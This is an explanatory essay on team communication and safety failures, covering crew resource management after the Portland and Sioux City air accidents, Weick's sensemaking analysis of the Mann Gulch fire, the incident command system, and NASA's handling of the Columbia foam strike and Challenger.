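A second accident showed that a crew could fail in this way even with plenty of time. On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people aboard, was approaching Portland, Oregon. When the crew lowered the landing gear, they heard a thump, and one of the lights that should have confirmed the gear was down stayed dark. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing.

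The first officer asked how much fuel was left. Later, when the captain proposed continuing for another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer warned him that this would leave them very low on fuel. The captain kept working on the landing gear and the cabin preparations. The engines then ran out of fuel and stopped one after another, and the aircraft crashed in a wooded suburb about six miles from the runway, killing ten people.

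In its 1979 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond to what his crew told him about it. The board also found that the other two crew members had either not fully understood how serious the situation was or not managed to convey their concern to him.

The Board asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to have its inspectors urge airlines to teach captains participative management and train other crew members to be assertive. Both were necessary because a first officer who speaks up achieves little if the captain doesn't listen. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United introduced a full training programme in 1981. The training was originally called "cockpit resource management". The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter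 to the FAA, explains that "crew" replaced "cockpit" when airlines began to include flight attendants and dispatchers.

For years the training was voluntary. In 1990 the Board asked the FAA to make it compulsory for large airlines. In 1991 the FAA instead offered them an alternative training scheme that included CRM, and said it was still considering a general requirement. A requirement took full effect in 1998, almost twenty years after the Portland crash.

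### A graded challenge

Telling a first officer to be assertive does not tell him what to say, so instructors teach a sequence of increasingly direct statements. One of the best-known versions is PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency), which Robert Besco, a former airline captain and psychologist, devised in the 1990s. A first officer might use it when a captain is approaching the runway too high and too fast and shows no sign of going around (abandoning the landing and trying again).

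| Step | Purpose | What the first officer might say |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Find out whether the captain has noticed | "What speed are you aiming for?" |
| Alert | State the problem | "We're twenty knots fast and well above the glide path." |
| Challenge | Say that the plan is unsafe and propose another | "Captain, this approach is unstable. We need to go around." |
| Emergency | Prevent the accident, by taking the controls if necessary | "I have control. Going around." |

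The first officer moves to the next step if the captain gives no satisfactory answer. A mild question is usually enough, and it avoids an argument when the captain has a good reason for what he is doing. If it isn't enough, the first officer already knows what comes next and does not have to decide under pressure how blunt to be. A captain with the same training can also recognise a challenge as part of the procedure rather than an insult.

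Schreuder's questions at Tenerife were probes. He would have given an alert by saying that the Pan Am crew had just reported being on the runway, and a challenge by telling the captain to stop. The Portland crew had ample time for all four steps, but Schreuder first spoke only fifteen seconds before the impact and spent more than two of them repeating himself. With so little time, a crew member has to skip the early steps, so the sequence can do harm if people learn it as a form of politeness.

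Many airlines also let either pilot call for a go-around. This resembles a sailor's authority to call a stop on a flight deck, and here too a false alarm usually does little harm. The flight engineer at Portland had no such simple option. To get the aircraft on the ground, he had to persuade the captain to give up a plan the captain thought was the cautious one.

### Sioux City

The most famous success of the new approach came on a flight that ended in a crash. On 19 July 1989, United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, was flying from Denver to Chicago when a large rotating disk in its tail engine broke apart. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. They had no procedure for this because the designers had considered it virtually impossible.

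Captain Alfred Haynes and his crew found that they could steer roughly by giving one of the two remaining engines more power than the other. Dennis Fitch, an off-duty United instructor who trained DC-10 pilots, was travelling as a passenger and offered to help. Haynes sent him back to see whether the control surfaces were moving, then put him in charge of the throttles for the rest of the flight. Meanwhile, Haynes and First Officer William Records struggled with the controls, and Second Officer Dudley Dvorak radioed United's maintenance staff for advice, but they had none.

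About 44 minutes after the engine failed, the crew reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft hit the runway hard and broke up. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived. The NTSB judged that the crew's performance greatly exceeded reasonable expectations. Pilots who later faced the same failure in a simulator could not land reliably, and the NTSB concluded that airlines could not usefully train crews for it.

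In a 1991 lecture at NASA, Haynes said they would not have made it if he had not let everybody contribute. He recalled that airlines had once treated the captain's word as final and lost aircraft because of it. But he also gave a great deal of credit to luck. It was daylight, the weather was good, the local hospitals were changing shifts and had twice their usual staff, and members of the Iowa Air National Guard were on duty at the airport.

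Fitch is a good example of deference to expertise because he had no position on that crew. Haynes gave him a vital job but remained in command and decided how to divide the work. Fitch knew the aircraft well, though nobody was an expert in flying a DC-10 without hydraulics, and unlike the others he had both hands free.

Haynes also had the advantage of knowing that he didn't know what to do. The KLM captain at Tenerife believed the runway was clear, and the captain at Portland believed he was dealing with the important problem. A captain who knows he needs help will probably ask for it, with or without CRM training. It is harder for CRM to help when the captain is confident and wrong, and Sioux City provides no evidence about whether it does.

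### What the NTSB found in 37 accidents

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) is the best place to start for evidence beyond the famous cases. American airlines in the larger-aircraft category had 293 accidents between 1978 and 1990. The Board carried out major investigations of 75 and cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor in 37, including Portland. The researchers identified 302 errors in those 37 accidents, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge somebody else's mistake.

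These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. The original investigators had cited 90 per cent of the unchallenged errors as causing or contributing to the accident. McCreary and colleagues give a figure of 17 accidents in 37, but they appear to have counted only those in which nobody challenged a bad tactical decision.

The captain was flying the aircraft in more than 80 per cent of the accidents, compared with about 50 per cent of ordinary flights, where the two pilots usually take turns. Captains may simply take over when conditions are difficult, so the researchers looked separately at the 15 accidents that seemed least open to this bias. The captain was flying in 13 of them. If captains flew half of such flights, chance alone would produce 13 or more about four times in a thousand. The Board still declined to draw a conclusion from this finding alone.

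Its letter to the FAA gives two reasons why a flight might be more dangerous with the captain at the controls. The first is that flying takes up attention the captain needs for making decisions. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying than when the first officer was. The second is that the junior pilot then has to catch mistakes, and may worry that questioning a decision will look like an attack on the captain's authority.

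Some mistakes are also harder to challenge than others. If the captain forgets to turn on a piece of equipment, the first officer can point it out. But the most common bad tactical decision was to continue an unstable approach instead of going around. No single moment marks this as a mistake, so the first officer can keep waiting in the hope that the captain will correct the approach. Of the 28 tactical errors that nobody challenged, 20 were failures to act.

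Crew members often hardly knew each other. In 11 of the 15 accidents for which the Board had the information, the captain and first officer were on their first day together, and more than half of all the first officers were in their first year in that position. The study does not establish how much new pairings increased the danger, because accident records contain little information about how often new pairs fly together without incident.

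A more serious weakness is that every flight in the sample ended in an accident. When a first officer challenges a captain and the captain listens, there is usually no accident for the Board to investigate. The study therefore shows that unchallenged errors are common in accidents, but it cannot show what proportion of errors crews normally catch or how many of these accidents a challenge would have prevented.

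### Whether the training works

Researchers usually judge CRM training by whether participants like it, learn from it and behave differently afterwards, and whether the organisation becomes safer. Salas, Burke and colleagues used these four criteria to review 58 published evaluations in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001). Participants generally liked the training, and most evaluations found better attitudes or knowledge and better teamwork, often in simulators. The reviewers could not tell whether the training had made flying safer.

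A second review by Salas, Wilson and colleagues, *Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?* (2006), covered 28 newer evaluations, including some from other dangerous industries that had adopted the training. Participants still liked it, but the results for learning and behaviour were more mixed, and it remained unclear whether the training improved safety. Reviews like this depend on what organisations choose to publish, and airlines have little reason to publish evidence that a course failed.

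O'Connor and colleagues (2008), including Salas, carried out a meta-analysis of 16 studies of CRM training. They found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. CRM has also spread to acute medical care, where O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014) combined 20 studies and found large effects on knowledge and behaviour and a small effect on attitudes. They found too little evidence to say whether patients fared better or whether the improvements lasted.

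The results for behaviour are better evidence than those for attitudes, since a pilot can agree on a questionnaire that first officers should speak up and still say nothing to an irritable captain. But crews may behave differently in a simulator because they know somebody is assessing them. Many evaluations also lack a control group, so the improvement may partly be due to practice, or to assessors knowing which crews had taken the course.

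Fatal accidents are too rare for accident rates to show whether the training works. The NTSB study counted 29 in which the Board had cited the crew, among all large American carriers over thirteen years. If training then cut such accidents by a third, the next thirteen years would have about 19, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. A single airline would have far too few accidents to measure the effect.

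Flying was also becoming safer for other reasons. In the same study, passenger deaths per million boardings fell from 0.42 in 1970–78 to 0.30 in 1979–85 and 0.18 in 1986–88. Most of this fall happened before CRM was compulsory, while airlines were introducing better aircraft, warning systems and simulators. Once nearly every airline teaches CRM, researchers also have no untrained group for comparison.

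In *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999), Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, who had helped to develop crew resource management training, wrote that accident rates would never provide strong evidence for or against it. They also reported that some pilots rejected the training, that its effect on attitudes faded without refresher courses, and that programmes designed in the United States did not transfer easily to countries with more respect for hierarchy. A Lufthansa safety manager, whom McCreary and colleagues quote, had argued in 1990 that such cultures particularly needed training in communication.

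Problems with authority in the cockpit have not disappeared. After an Afriqiyah Airways Airbus crashed in Libya in May 2010, Dutch investigators said there might have been such a problem on board, FlightGlobal reported. They noted that none of the three pilots in the cockpit was monitoring the flight path.

Researchers have since turned to ordinary flights for better evidence. Helmreich's group at the University of Texas developed audits in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit and the airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees. The observer records the crew's errors, who notices them and what happens next. These audits include the mistakes that a first officer catches in time, which accident files mostly leave out, although pilots may behave better when they are being watched.

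## Mann Gulch: a fire crew that lost its understanding of the situation

At Mann Gulch, in Montana, a foreman found a way to survive a wildfire but his crew would not follow him, whereas the crew at Tenerife had not pressed their doubts about their captain's mistake. The fire overran the crew on 5 August 1949 and killed thirteen firefighters. Twelve of them were smokejumpers, who parachute into roadless country to put out fires while they are still small. The US Forest Service had not lost a smokejumper in a decade of jumping. Norman Maclean, who taught at the University of Chicago, spent his last years investigating the deaths for *Young Men and Fire* (1992). Weick's 1993 article, which drew on the book, made the fire one of the best-known cases in research on sensemaking.

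### From the landing to the turn

*Mann Gulch Fire* (Rothermel, 1993) gives the most careful timetable. Rothermel, a Forest Service scientist, had built mathematical models of how fires spread, and he applied them to the evidence that Maclean and Laird Robinson, a former smokejumper, had collected.

A ranger spotted the fire at about 12:25 p.m., burning near the top of the ridge on the south side of the gulch, a small valley that runs down to the Missouri River. The temperature in Helena, twenty miles away, reached 97°F. By about three o'clock, when the smokejumpers were circling overhead, the fire covered 50 to 60 acres and looked fairly quiet. The jumpers expected to have it under control by ten the next morning, according to *Announcing Mann Gulch Staff Ride* (2011), a notice on a fire-leadership blog.

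Sixteen smokejumpers had taken off, but one was airsick and stayed on the plane. The other fifteen, led by their foreman, Wagner Dodge, had landed by 4:10. Turbulence forced the pilot to drop the cargo from higher than usual. The radio's parachute failed to open and the radio smashed. The men did not finish gathering their scattered gear until nearly five o'clock. Robert Sallee, one of the three survivors, told the official inquiry that he had looked at the fire and "decided it wasn't bad". He thought it had done most of its burning for the day.

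Dodge heard someone shouting near the fire and went to find out who it was. He told his second in command, William Hellman, to lead the crew along the north side of the gulch towards the river. Near the head of the fire, Dodge met James Harrison, a fire guard who had been fighting it alone for four hours. Dodge decided it was unsafe to attack the fire from the ridge. He and Harrison had a quick meal and caught up with the crew at about 5:40.

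The men now planned to approach the fire from the river, with the wind behind them. Sallee and another survivor, Walter Rumsey, both said that nobody was worried, although Sallee thought he heard Dodge call the thicket around them a death trap. The wind had strengthened, and a ranger trying to walk up from the river estimated gusts of 40 miles an hour. Burning debris had blown across the mouth of the gulch and started new fires below the crew. At about 5:45, Dodge saw flames between his men and the river and turned them round.

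### Eleven minutes

The crew headed back up the gulch, climbing gradually across a steep, rocky slope. At about 5:53 Dodge told them to drop their heavy tools. Two minutes later, as the trees gave way to open grass, he stopped and lit the grass in front of him with a book match. He wanted to burn off a patch of ground so that the main fire would have no fuel there. He called to the men to join him in it, but somebody answered, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here!"

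Rothermel's estimates show how quickly the crew was losing ground. The distances in the last column are Dodge's own.

| Stage | Distance covered | Crew's speed (feet per minute) | Fire's speed (feet per minute) | Fire's distance behind at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the turn to the order to drop tools, 5:45–5:53 | 450 yards | 170 | 170–280 | 150–200 yards |
| From there to the escape fire, 5:53–5:55 | 240 yards | 360 | 360–610 | 75–100 yards |
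| From the escape fire on | About 100 yards for the slowest men | 400 | 600–750 | 50 yards |

The men went faster at each stage, but the fire accelerated more. The thinning trees let the wind reach the ground, and dry grass burns faster than forest litter. By the last stage the fire was moving at an average of about 660 feet per minute. A man running at 400 feet per minute with a 50-yard lead would lose 260 feet every minute, so the fire would catch him in about 35 seconds. Rothermel, who gave the men a slightly longer head start, estimated 45 seconds, and Dodge had guessed 30.

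Dodge lay down in the ashes. In a statement reproduced by Wildfire Today, he recalled three gusts of hot air that almost lifted him from the ground. By 6:10 he could stand, and he had no burns. Sallee and Rumsey climbed straight up the slope, along the far side of Dodge's fire, and found a gap in the rock wall below the ridge. Hellman also got over the ridge, but died of his burns the next day. The Forest Service took the time of the disaster from Harrison's watch, whose hands had melted at 5:56.

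The figures are less exact than they look, and Rothermel warned that nobody can verify them. Another victim's watch read 5:42. A member of the inquiry team later persuaded both Sallee and Rumsey to change their testimony about the timing. If the men died earlier, they may have moved at different speeds, though the estimates of the fire's speed depend on fuel, slope and wind, not on the watch.

### Weick's argument: two losses that fed each other

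Weick (1993) wrote *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* to explain why organisations break down. He considered the crew a minimal organisation, held together mainly by its roles. The leader judged the situation and chose the route. The second in command walked at the back, repeated orders and made sure the men understood them. The rest cleared the ground around the fire. Because the Forest Service drew each crew from a larger pool, many of the men hardly knew one another or Dodge.

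In Weick's account, the crew's roles began to fail when Dodge went to find Harrison. Hellman, who was used to passing on orders, now had to give them, and nobody took his place at the back. The line stretched out. David Navon, a former paratrooper, seemed to be trying to take over as leader. The order to drop tools weakened the roles further, because the men's identity as firefighters depended on their tools. Weick thought Dodge then lost his remaining authority, so his next order sounded like madness to the crew.

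The men's understanding of the fire was failing too. They had expected what they called a 10:00 fire, one that a crew could surround by ten the next morning. This fire was behaving differently, but Dodge and Harrison had stopped to eat and Navon was taking photographs, which suggested it was not very serious. Then Dodge, the foreman, turned them away from the river, where they would have been safe, and most of them could not see why. Finally he lit a fire on what looked like their only way out.

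Weick's main claim is that these two losses reinforced each other. When roles weaken, people have fewer colleagues to check their impressions with, so they understand less. Orders then make less sense to them, and the roles weaken further. He called the end of this process a "cosmology episode", in which people feel that the world is no longer orderly and also lose the means of restoring order. Following Freud, he argued that the crew panicked because the group had disintegrated, though the reverse seems more obvious.

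A group can stop the spiral if losing either its understanding or its structure makes its members work harder at the other. Puzzled people can move closer together, ask who is in charge and compare what they have seen. People who have lost touch with their leader can try harder to understand the danger for themselves. Weick suggested that Dodge, Sallee and Rumsey may have done the latter.

### Four sources of resilience

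Weick then proposed four things that might have kept the crew from falling apart. One was improvisation, and his example was Dodge's fire. It surprised him because people under severe pressure usually fall back on what they have practised most, as most of the crew did when they ran. James Fenimore Cooper had described such a fire in an 1827 novel about the prairie, but there is no evidence that Dodge knew of it. Most of Dodge's experience was in timber, where an escape fire burns too slowly to help. But he knew that a fire needs fuel, and Forest Service guidelines told firefighters to start a backfire if they could and to choose for themselves where the fire would hit them. Weick thought Dodge had combined things he already knew in a new way. If crews were expected to improvise as part of the job, more of them might invent such a solution, or recognise it when somebody else did.

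A virtual role system is each member's mental picture of the whole crew, much like the sense of the whole that carrier crews keep in mind. At Mann Gulch, such a picture might have led someone to take Hellman's place at the back of the line. It might also have helped the men imagine how the foreman saw the problem, so that they were less puzzled when he lit the escape fire and burned the grass.

Weick used "an attitude of wisdom" to mean acting on what one knows while remaining aware that it may be wrong or incomplete. He related this attitude to the crew's first impression that the fire was routine. Smokejumpers succeeded by putting fires out early, so the better they did their job, the less they learned about large ones. Wisdom in this sense also excludes extreme caution, because people who are afraid of finding out more stop being curious, much as overconfident people do.

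Respectful interaction requires people to trust what others report, report honestly themselves, and take their own perceptions seriously. Weick's example was Sallee and Rumsey, who stayed together. After they got through the rock, Rumsey collapsed into a juniper bush, where he would soon have burned to death. Sallee stood beside him without a word until he got up, and they ran on to a rockslide. Weick argued that a partner provides a second source of ideas and helps keep fear under control.

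### How well the argument holds up

Weick had not been to Mann Gulch and took his facts from Maclean. A series of posts on a blog about academic writing, including *Error and Blame, part 3* (2015), attacks how he used them. The series quotes Weick's 2007 account of how he came to write the article. He had agreed to give a lecture, found he had nothing to talk about, and drew on a single book he had read as an "armchair ethnographer".

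In the 1993 article, Weick defended relying on that book. Maclean had interviewed Sallee and Rumsey, taken them back to the gulch, searched the archives, found objects the crew had left behind and worked with Rothermel on the fire's speed. This is good evidence of where people went and roughly when, but much weaker evidence of what the thirteen men who died were thinking, which Weick's argument depends on. Weick could not know whether anyone who put down his tools felt that he had stopped being a firefighter.

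The blog also disputes what Weick called the crew's "stubborn belief" in a 10:00 fire. According to *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), Maclean wrote that smokejumpers of the time called every fire they jumped on a ten o'clock fire. Forest Service policy since the 1930s had been to control fires by ten in the morning. Maclean also reported that the crew gave up hope of meeting this target once Dodge decided to attack from the river, which would take longer. The blog seems right about this, but the crew could have given up on the deadline without seeing that they were in danger. Both survivors said that the crew was not worried at 5:40. Their testimony supports Weick's broader point that the crew underestimated the fire, though it does not show that the men held on to a belief despite the evidence.

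Weick called the disaster a "dramatic failure of leadership" and compared Dodge unfavourably with airline captains who build a team in their preflight briefings. He allowed that poor training or a culture of individual work might explain the failure, and that even a good leader can lose a group in such conditions. According to the blog, however, Maclean thought Dodge had led admirably and denied that the men panicked. The blog also argues that Weick's focus on the crew draws attention away from the policy that sent them there.

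The passages the blog quotes from Weick don't answer these particular charges, but they suggest how he saw such work. In 2003 he wrote that people in times of change need plausible stories that work. He also reported that some firefighters thought his analysis was better than their own investigation. Butcher notes that the Forest Service has used his analyses in technical publications on crew cohesion and preventing deaths, and the Bureau of Land Management has used his work with Sutcliffe in leadership training. His account could be useful in training even if it is wrong about why these men died.

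Parts of Weick's account fit poorly with Rothermel's reconstruction, which is a more independent test. The official report placed all the discarded tools within a circle 100 feet across, so the crew was still together when Dodge ordered them to drop their tools, and they obeyed. Their average speed then doubled. Four of the dead lay 375 yards beyond the escape fire. Rothermel calculated that these four were probably already ahead of Dodge when he lit it, so they may never have heard the order to enter it, which Weick says they rejected.

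It is also doubtful that Sallee and Rumsey survived because they were partners. A third man followed them to the foot of the rock wall but did not go through the gap, and died there. Hellman climbed on the other side of Dodge's fire, which put him between the two fires. The route a man took may have mattered more than whether he had a partner.

However, the crew seems to have lost most of its time before anything had visibly collapsed. The men spent eight minutes on the first 450 yards, carrying their packs and tools. At the pace they reached after dropping the tools, this would have taken less than four minutes. They would then have reached the site of the escape fire nearly five minutes ahead of the main fire, perhaps with time to climb the remaining 100 to 140 yards to the rock wall. They may not have been able to keep up that pace on such a slope, since one man had nearly given out as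 it was. Rothermel suspected that they did not hurry because the fires below them had only just started and did not yet look deadly. This supports Weick's emphasis on understanding, but it suggests that misreading the fire and the ground mattered more than the loss of roles.

Whiteman and Cooper (2011), in *Ecological sensemaking*, use an ethnographic account from the subarctic and a new analysis of the Mann Gulch data to argue that Weick paid too little attention to how people make sense of landscapes and natural processes. They think people who know a place well notice subtle signs in it, and they call the inability to make sense of such signs a hidden vulnerability. Rothermel's account gives an example. As the crew moved from timber into grass, the vegetation looked lighter, but the fire behind them was about to move much faster, and the men may not have realised it.

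*On the Making of Sense in Sensemaking* (Introna, 2018) surveys related criticisms of Weick's general theory. Other scholars object that the theory concentrates on deliberate interpretation at moments of breakdown and neglects people's bodies, their emotions and the institutions around them. At Mann Gulch, one of those institutions was an agency with a rule that fires should be under control by ten in the morning.

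Rothermel compared the crew with 73 firefighters trapped by the Butte fire in Idaho in 1985. They spent an hour or two in cleared areas larger than football fields, under reflective shelters that each of them carried. Nobody died, though five needed hospital treatment, mainly for heat exhaustion, smoke inhalation and dehydration. They had radios, trained leaders and practice in using the shelters, and none of them tried to run. Investigators estimated that at least 60 would have died without the shelters and cleared areas. The crews stayed together, as Weick would have hoped, but they also had a safe place prepared in advance, and this one case is not enough to show how much each factor helped.

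### When the leader is the expert

At Mann Gulch, the highest-ranking man, Dodge, also had the best idea, whereas deference to expertise usually brings to mind a senior person who won't listen to a junior one who knows something. Nobody silenced the crew, and somebody told Dodge exactly what he thought of his plan. But the others could not recognise Dodge's expertise. Rothermel thinks they paused beside him for fifteen seconds at most. They had that long to decide whether a man they hardly knew, who was starting a second fire in front of them, had found a way out or lost his mind, and running was a reasonable choice given what they knew.

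More trust in Dodge might have saved them, but trust alone cannot be the remedy, because the KLM crew at Tenerife trusted their captain and died because he was wrong. It would have been safer if the whole crew at Mann Gulch had already known what an escape fire was. The Forest Service later added the technique to firefighters' training, so a crew no longer has to judge a strange idea on the spot.

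### South Canyon

On 6 July 1994, strong winds drove the South Canyon fire up a steep slope on Storm King Mountain in Colorado, killing fourteen firefighters, some of whom still had their packs or tools. In *Drop Your Tools* (1996), Weick compared this fire with Mann Gulch and blamed all 27 deaths on a failure to drop heavy equipment and move faster. His explanation fits South Canyon better than Mann Gulch, where the position of the tools suggests that the men did drop them. *A "worldview" of disaster*, a case study of South Canyon, argues that an organisation's general view of its work influences how its members interpret events and make decisions. In *Collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) extended Weick's argument to a 2013 fire in Arizona that killed nineteen. These studies all start from a disaster, so they cannot show how often equally confused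 crews escape safely.

### The incident command system

By the time of the South Canyon fire, American fire services already had a standard way of organising strangers in an emergency, called the incident command system. Fire agencies in California developed it in the 1970s, after a disastrous season in which departments with different ranks, vocabularies and radio channels struggled to work together. The system is a temporary structure, and people fill, hand over and dissolve its roles as the emergency requires.

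The first officer to arrive becomes the incident commander and at first is responsible for everything. If the fire grows, the commander hands parts of the job to other people. An operations chief directs the firefighting, a planning chief tracks the situation and works out what may happen next, and others look after supplies and costs. Operations can be divided again by area or task, so that each supervisor directs only about three to seven people. When a more qualified commander takes over, the outgoing one explains the situation, the plan and where everyone is, and the crews learn who is now in charge. As the fire dies down, the commander closes roles that are no longer needed.

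In *The Incident Command System* (2001), Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts studied how a large county fire department in California used this system. They wanted to know how an organisation with so many rules and titles could also be flexible, and identified four ways it changed its structure during an incident.

- **Structure elaborating** means building the organisation while the work is already under way, beginning with the first crew on the scene and adding roles as the need for them becomes clear.
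- **Role switching** means moving people between roles. A captain who commands a fire for its first ten minutes may then run one side of it under somebody else.
- **Authority migrating** means letting a decision pass to the person with the relevant expertise while the formal chart stays the same.
- **System resetting** means pulling back when a plan fails and reorganising around a new one.

The department also let firefighters improvise, as long as their actions fitted the overall aim and did not endanger other crews. Supervisors worked to maintain a shared understanding of the incident and passed it on whenever a role changed hands. Weick thought the Mann Gulch crew lacked something close to this. When Dodge left to find Harrison, a proper handover would have made clear that Hellman was in command and who would take Hellman's place at the back. When he returned, Dodge could have told the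 crew what he had seen.

Bigley and Roberts studied one experienced department through interviews, observation and documents. They did not compare its injuries or losses with those of departments that worked differently, so they explain how the system can be flexible but do not show that it makes firefighters safer. The system also depends on people having learned their roles before the emergency. The men at Mann Gulch knew theirs and followed Dodge's orders to turn round and to drop their tools, but his last order was to do something that none of them had learned as part of any role.

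## The shuttle Columbia: engineers who were heard but not followed

A piece of foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch on 16 January 2003. Unlike the crew at Mann Gulch, who had seconds to judge an unfamiliar idea, NASA's engineers had sixteen days to persuade their managers to look at the wing, but they did not succeed. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, sixteen minutes before it was due to land, and all seven astronauts died.

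A shuttle rode into space attached to a large, foam-insulated tank of extremely cold fuel. Heat-resistant tiles covered most of the shuttle's underside, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) formed the front edges of its wings. About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a block of foam came off the tank and made a hole in one of these panels. During re-entry, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing from inside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

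The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the sixteen-day flight from emails, logs and meeting transcripts. This evidence is better than the evidence from Tenerife and Mann Gulch because much of it shows what people thought before they knew how the flight would end.

### Three requests for a picture

Engineers who review launch film noticed the strike the morning after the launch. They had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. One was out of focus because nobody had maintained its lens properly. The engineers' chairman, Bob Page, therefore asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to try to get military pictures of the wing in orbit. Procedures for this had long existed, but people rarely used them, according to a NASA teaching case (2013).

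That afternoon, before anybody had analysed the strike, senior managers agreed that it was not a safety problem and could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. By Tuesday 21 January they were part of a Debris Assessment Team drawn from NASA and its contractors. The team agreed that it could not estimate the damage reliably without better pictures, and its members asked for them twice more.

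| Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, for the film reviewers, 17 January | Wayne Hale | Hale phoned a Defense Department representative on 22 January, and the military began looking for suitable cameras. Linda Ham had the work stopped. |
| Bob White, a contractor's manager with staff on the team, 21 January | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin phoned another military office to ask what it would take. Ham's decision ended this too. |
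| Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chairman, 21 January | Paul Shack, a manager in his own engineering department | Shack told him the next day that the managers responsible for the shuttle vehicle were not asking for outside pictures. |

Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, the senior managers in charge of the flight. When Austin told her about the calls, she asked several managers, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. The managers said no, and NASA cancelled its request to the military within ninety minutes of making it. No one found out how good the pictures would be or what they would cost. According to notes that the Board obtained, Ham said that even if they saw something, they could do nothing about it.

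Ham later said that she had never received a formal request, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). She told reporters that she had spent much of 22 January trying to find out who wanted the pictures and had learned nothing, according to The New York Times (2003). Her account largely agrees with the Board's, since she did look for the source of the request, but among managers. The engineers misunderstood her in turn, taking the refusal as a final answer to Rocha's request when it was partly a response to Hale's call.

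On 23 January a flight director emailed Columbia's commander and pilot about the strike only so that a reporter's question would not surprise them. He told them there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

### A damage model outside its range

Boeing's engineers had meanwhile estimated the damage with a formula called Crater. It was developed in the 1960s to predict how deeply tiny meteoroids would penetrate a spacecraft, and was later adapted to shuttle tiles. For a projectile of a given shape, density and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter. The formula also contains a constant fitted to test results.

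Those tests had used projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume. Its speed and density were within the tested range, but nobody knew whether the formula still worked for something so big. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. He did not consult the more experienced group in California that had just handed the work over to his office.

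Crater predicted that the foam would have gone deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted the prediction because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests and ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. But the tests showed only that it overestimated the damage from small pieces.

For the wing's front edge, the team used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated with ice in 1984. It predicted that debris would penetrate an RCC panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. Only one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel, at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the team judged that the panel would survive a strike at up to 21 degrees, a limit just high enough to dismiss that scenario. After the accident, investigators fired a block of foam at a real panel and knocked a hole in it about 16 inches across.

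The team presented its results early on 24 January to a room so full that people stood in the hallway. The engineers stressed how uncertain they were, particularly about where the foam had hit, but concluded that their analysis did not show a threat to the flight. An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, summarised this for the Mission Management Team without the engineers' slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, its angle and where it had struck. Ham asked whether the only consequence would be replacing tiles after landing, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis, and the official minutes left out the discussion.

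### Having to prove the danger

NASA normally expected people to show that a flight was safe, so an unanswered question counted as a reason to stop or investigate. During Columbia's flight, managers instead expected the engineers to show that it was unsafe. A contractor's manager told the Debris Assessment Team that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". Most of the team later told the Board that they did not know what this meant. To establish such a need, they would have had to show that the foam had probably caused serious damage, which they could not do without the pictures.

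The engineers' lack of information therefore weakened their case for getting more. If the managers had needed proof that the wing was sound, the same analysis would have given them a strong reason to look. The engineers considered a slide about pictures for their presentation but dropped it.

The engineers did not know that Columbia was doomed, and did not claim to. On 26 January Rocha himself wrote that the last part of the analysis showed no threat to the flight. The next day, other engineers agreed with the overall conclusion, although most of the structural engineers still wanted pictures. Elsewhere in NASA, two landing-gear specialists worried that heat might burst the tyres, and one arranged simulated landings with two flat tyres. Neither considered that the shuttle might break up. The engineers did understand better than the managers how much the analysis depended on guesses.

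The same reversal had happened before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Why The Accident Occurred*, the second part of its report, the Board cited the presidential commission's finding that NASA had made a contractor prove it was not safe to launch.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied that earlier accident in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for how people gradually come to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has yet come of it.

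Challenger's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber rings sealing the joints. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but from 1981 engineers found that it had eroded some of them. They investigated, decided there was still a margin of safety, and accepted some erosion, and later more. The evening before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised NASA in a teleconference not to launch below 53°F. The seals had been at that temperature on the coldest previous launch, after which engineers had found the worst leakage. But gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm day, so the evidence was not conclusive, and NASA's managers attacked the argument. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The next morning a joint failed and Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its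 flight, killing all seven aboard.

Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, but that years of small, well-documented decisions had changed what they considered an acceptable risk. She rejected the usual explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, also describes her idea of "structural secrecy", in which poor communication between the layers of an organisation makes the problem worse.

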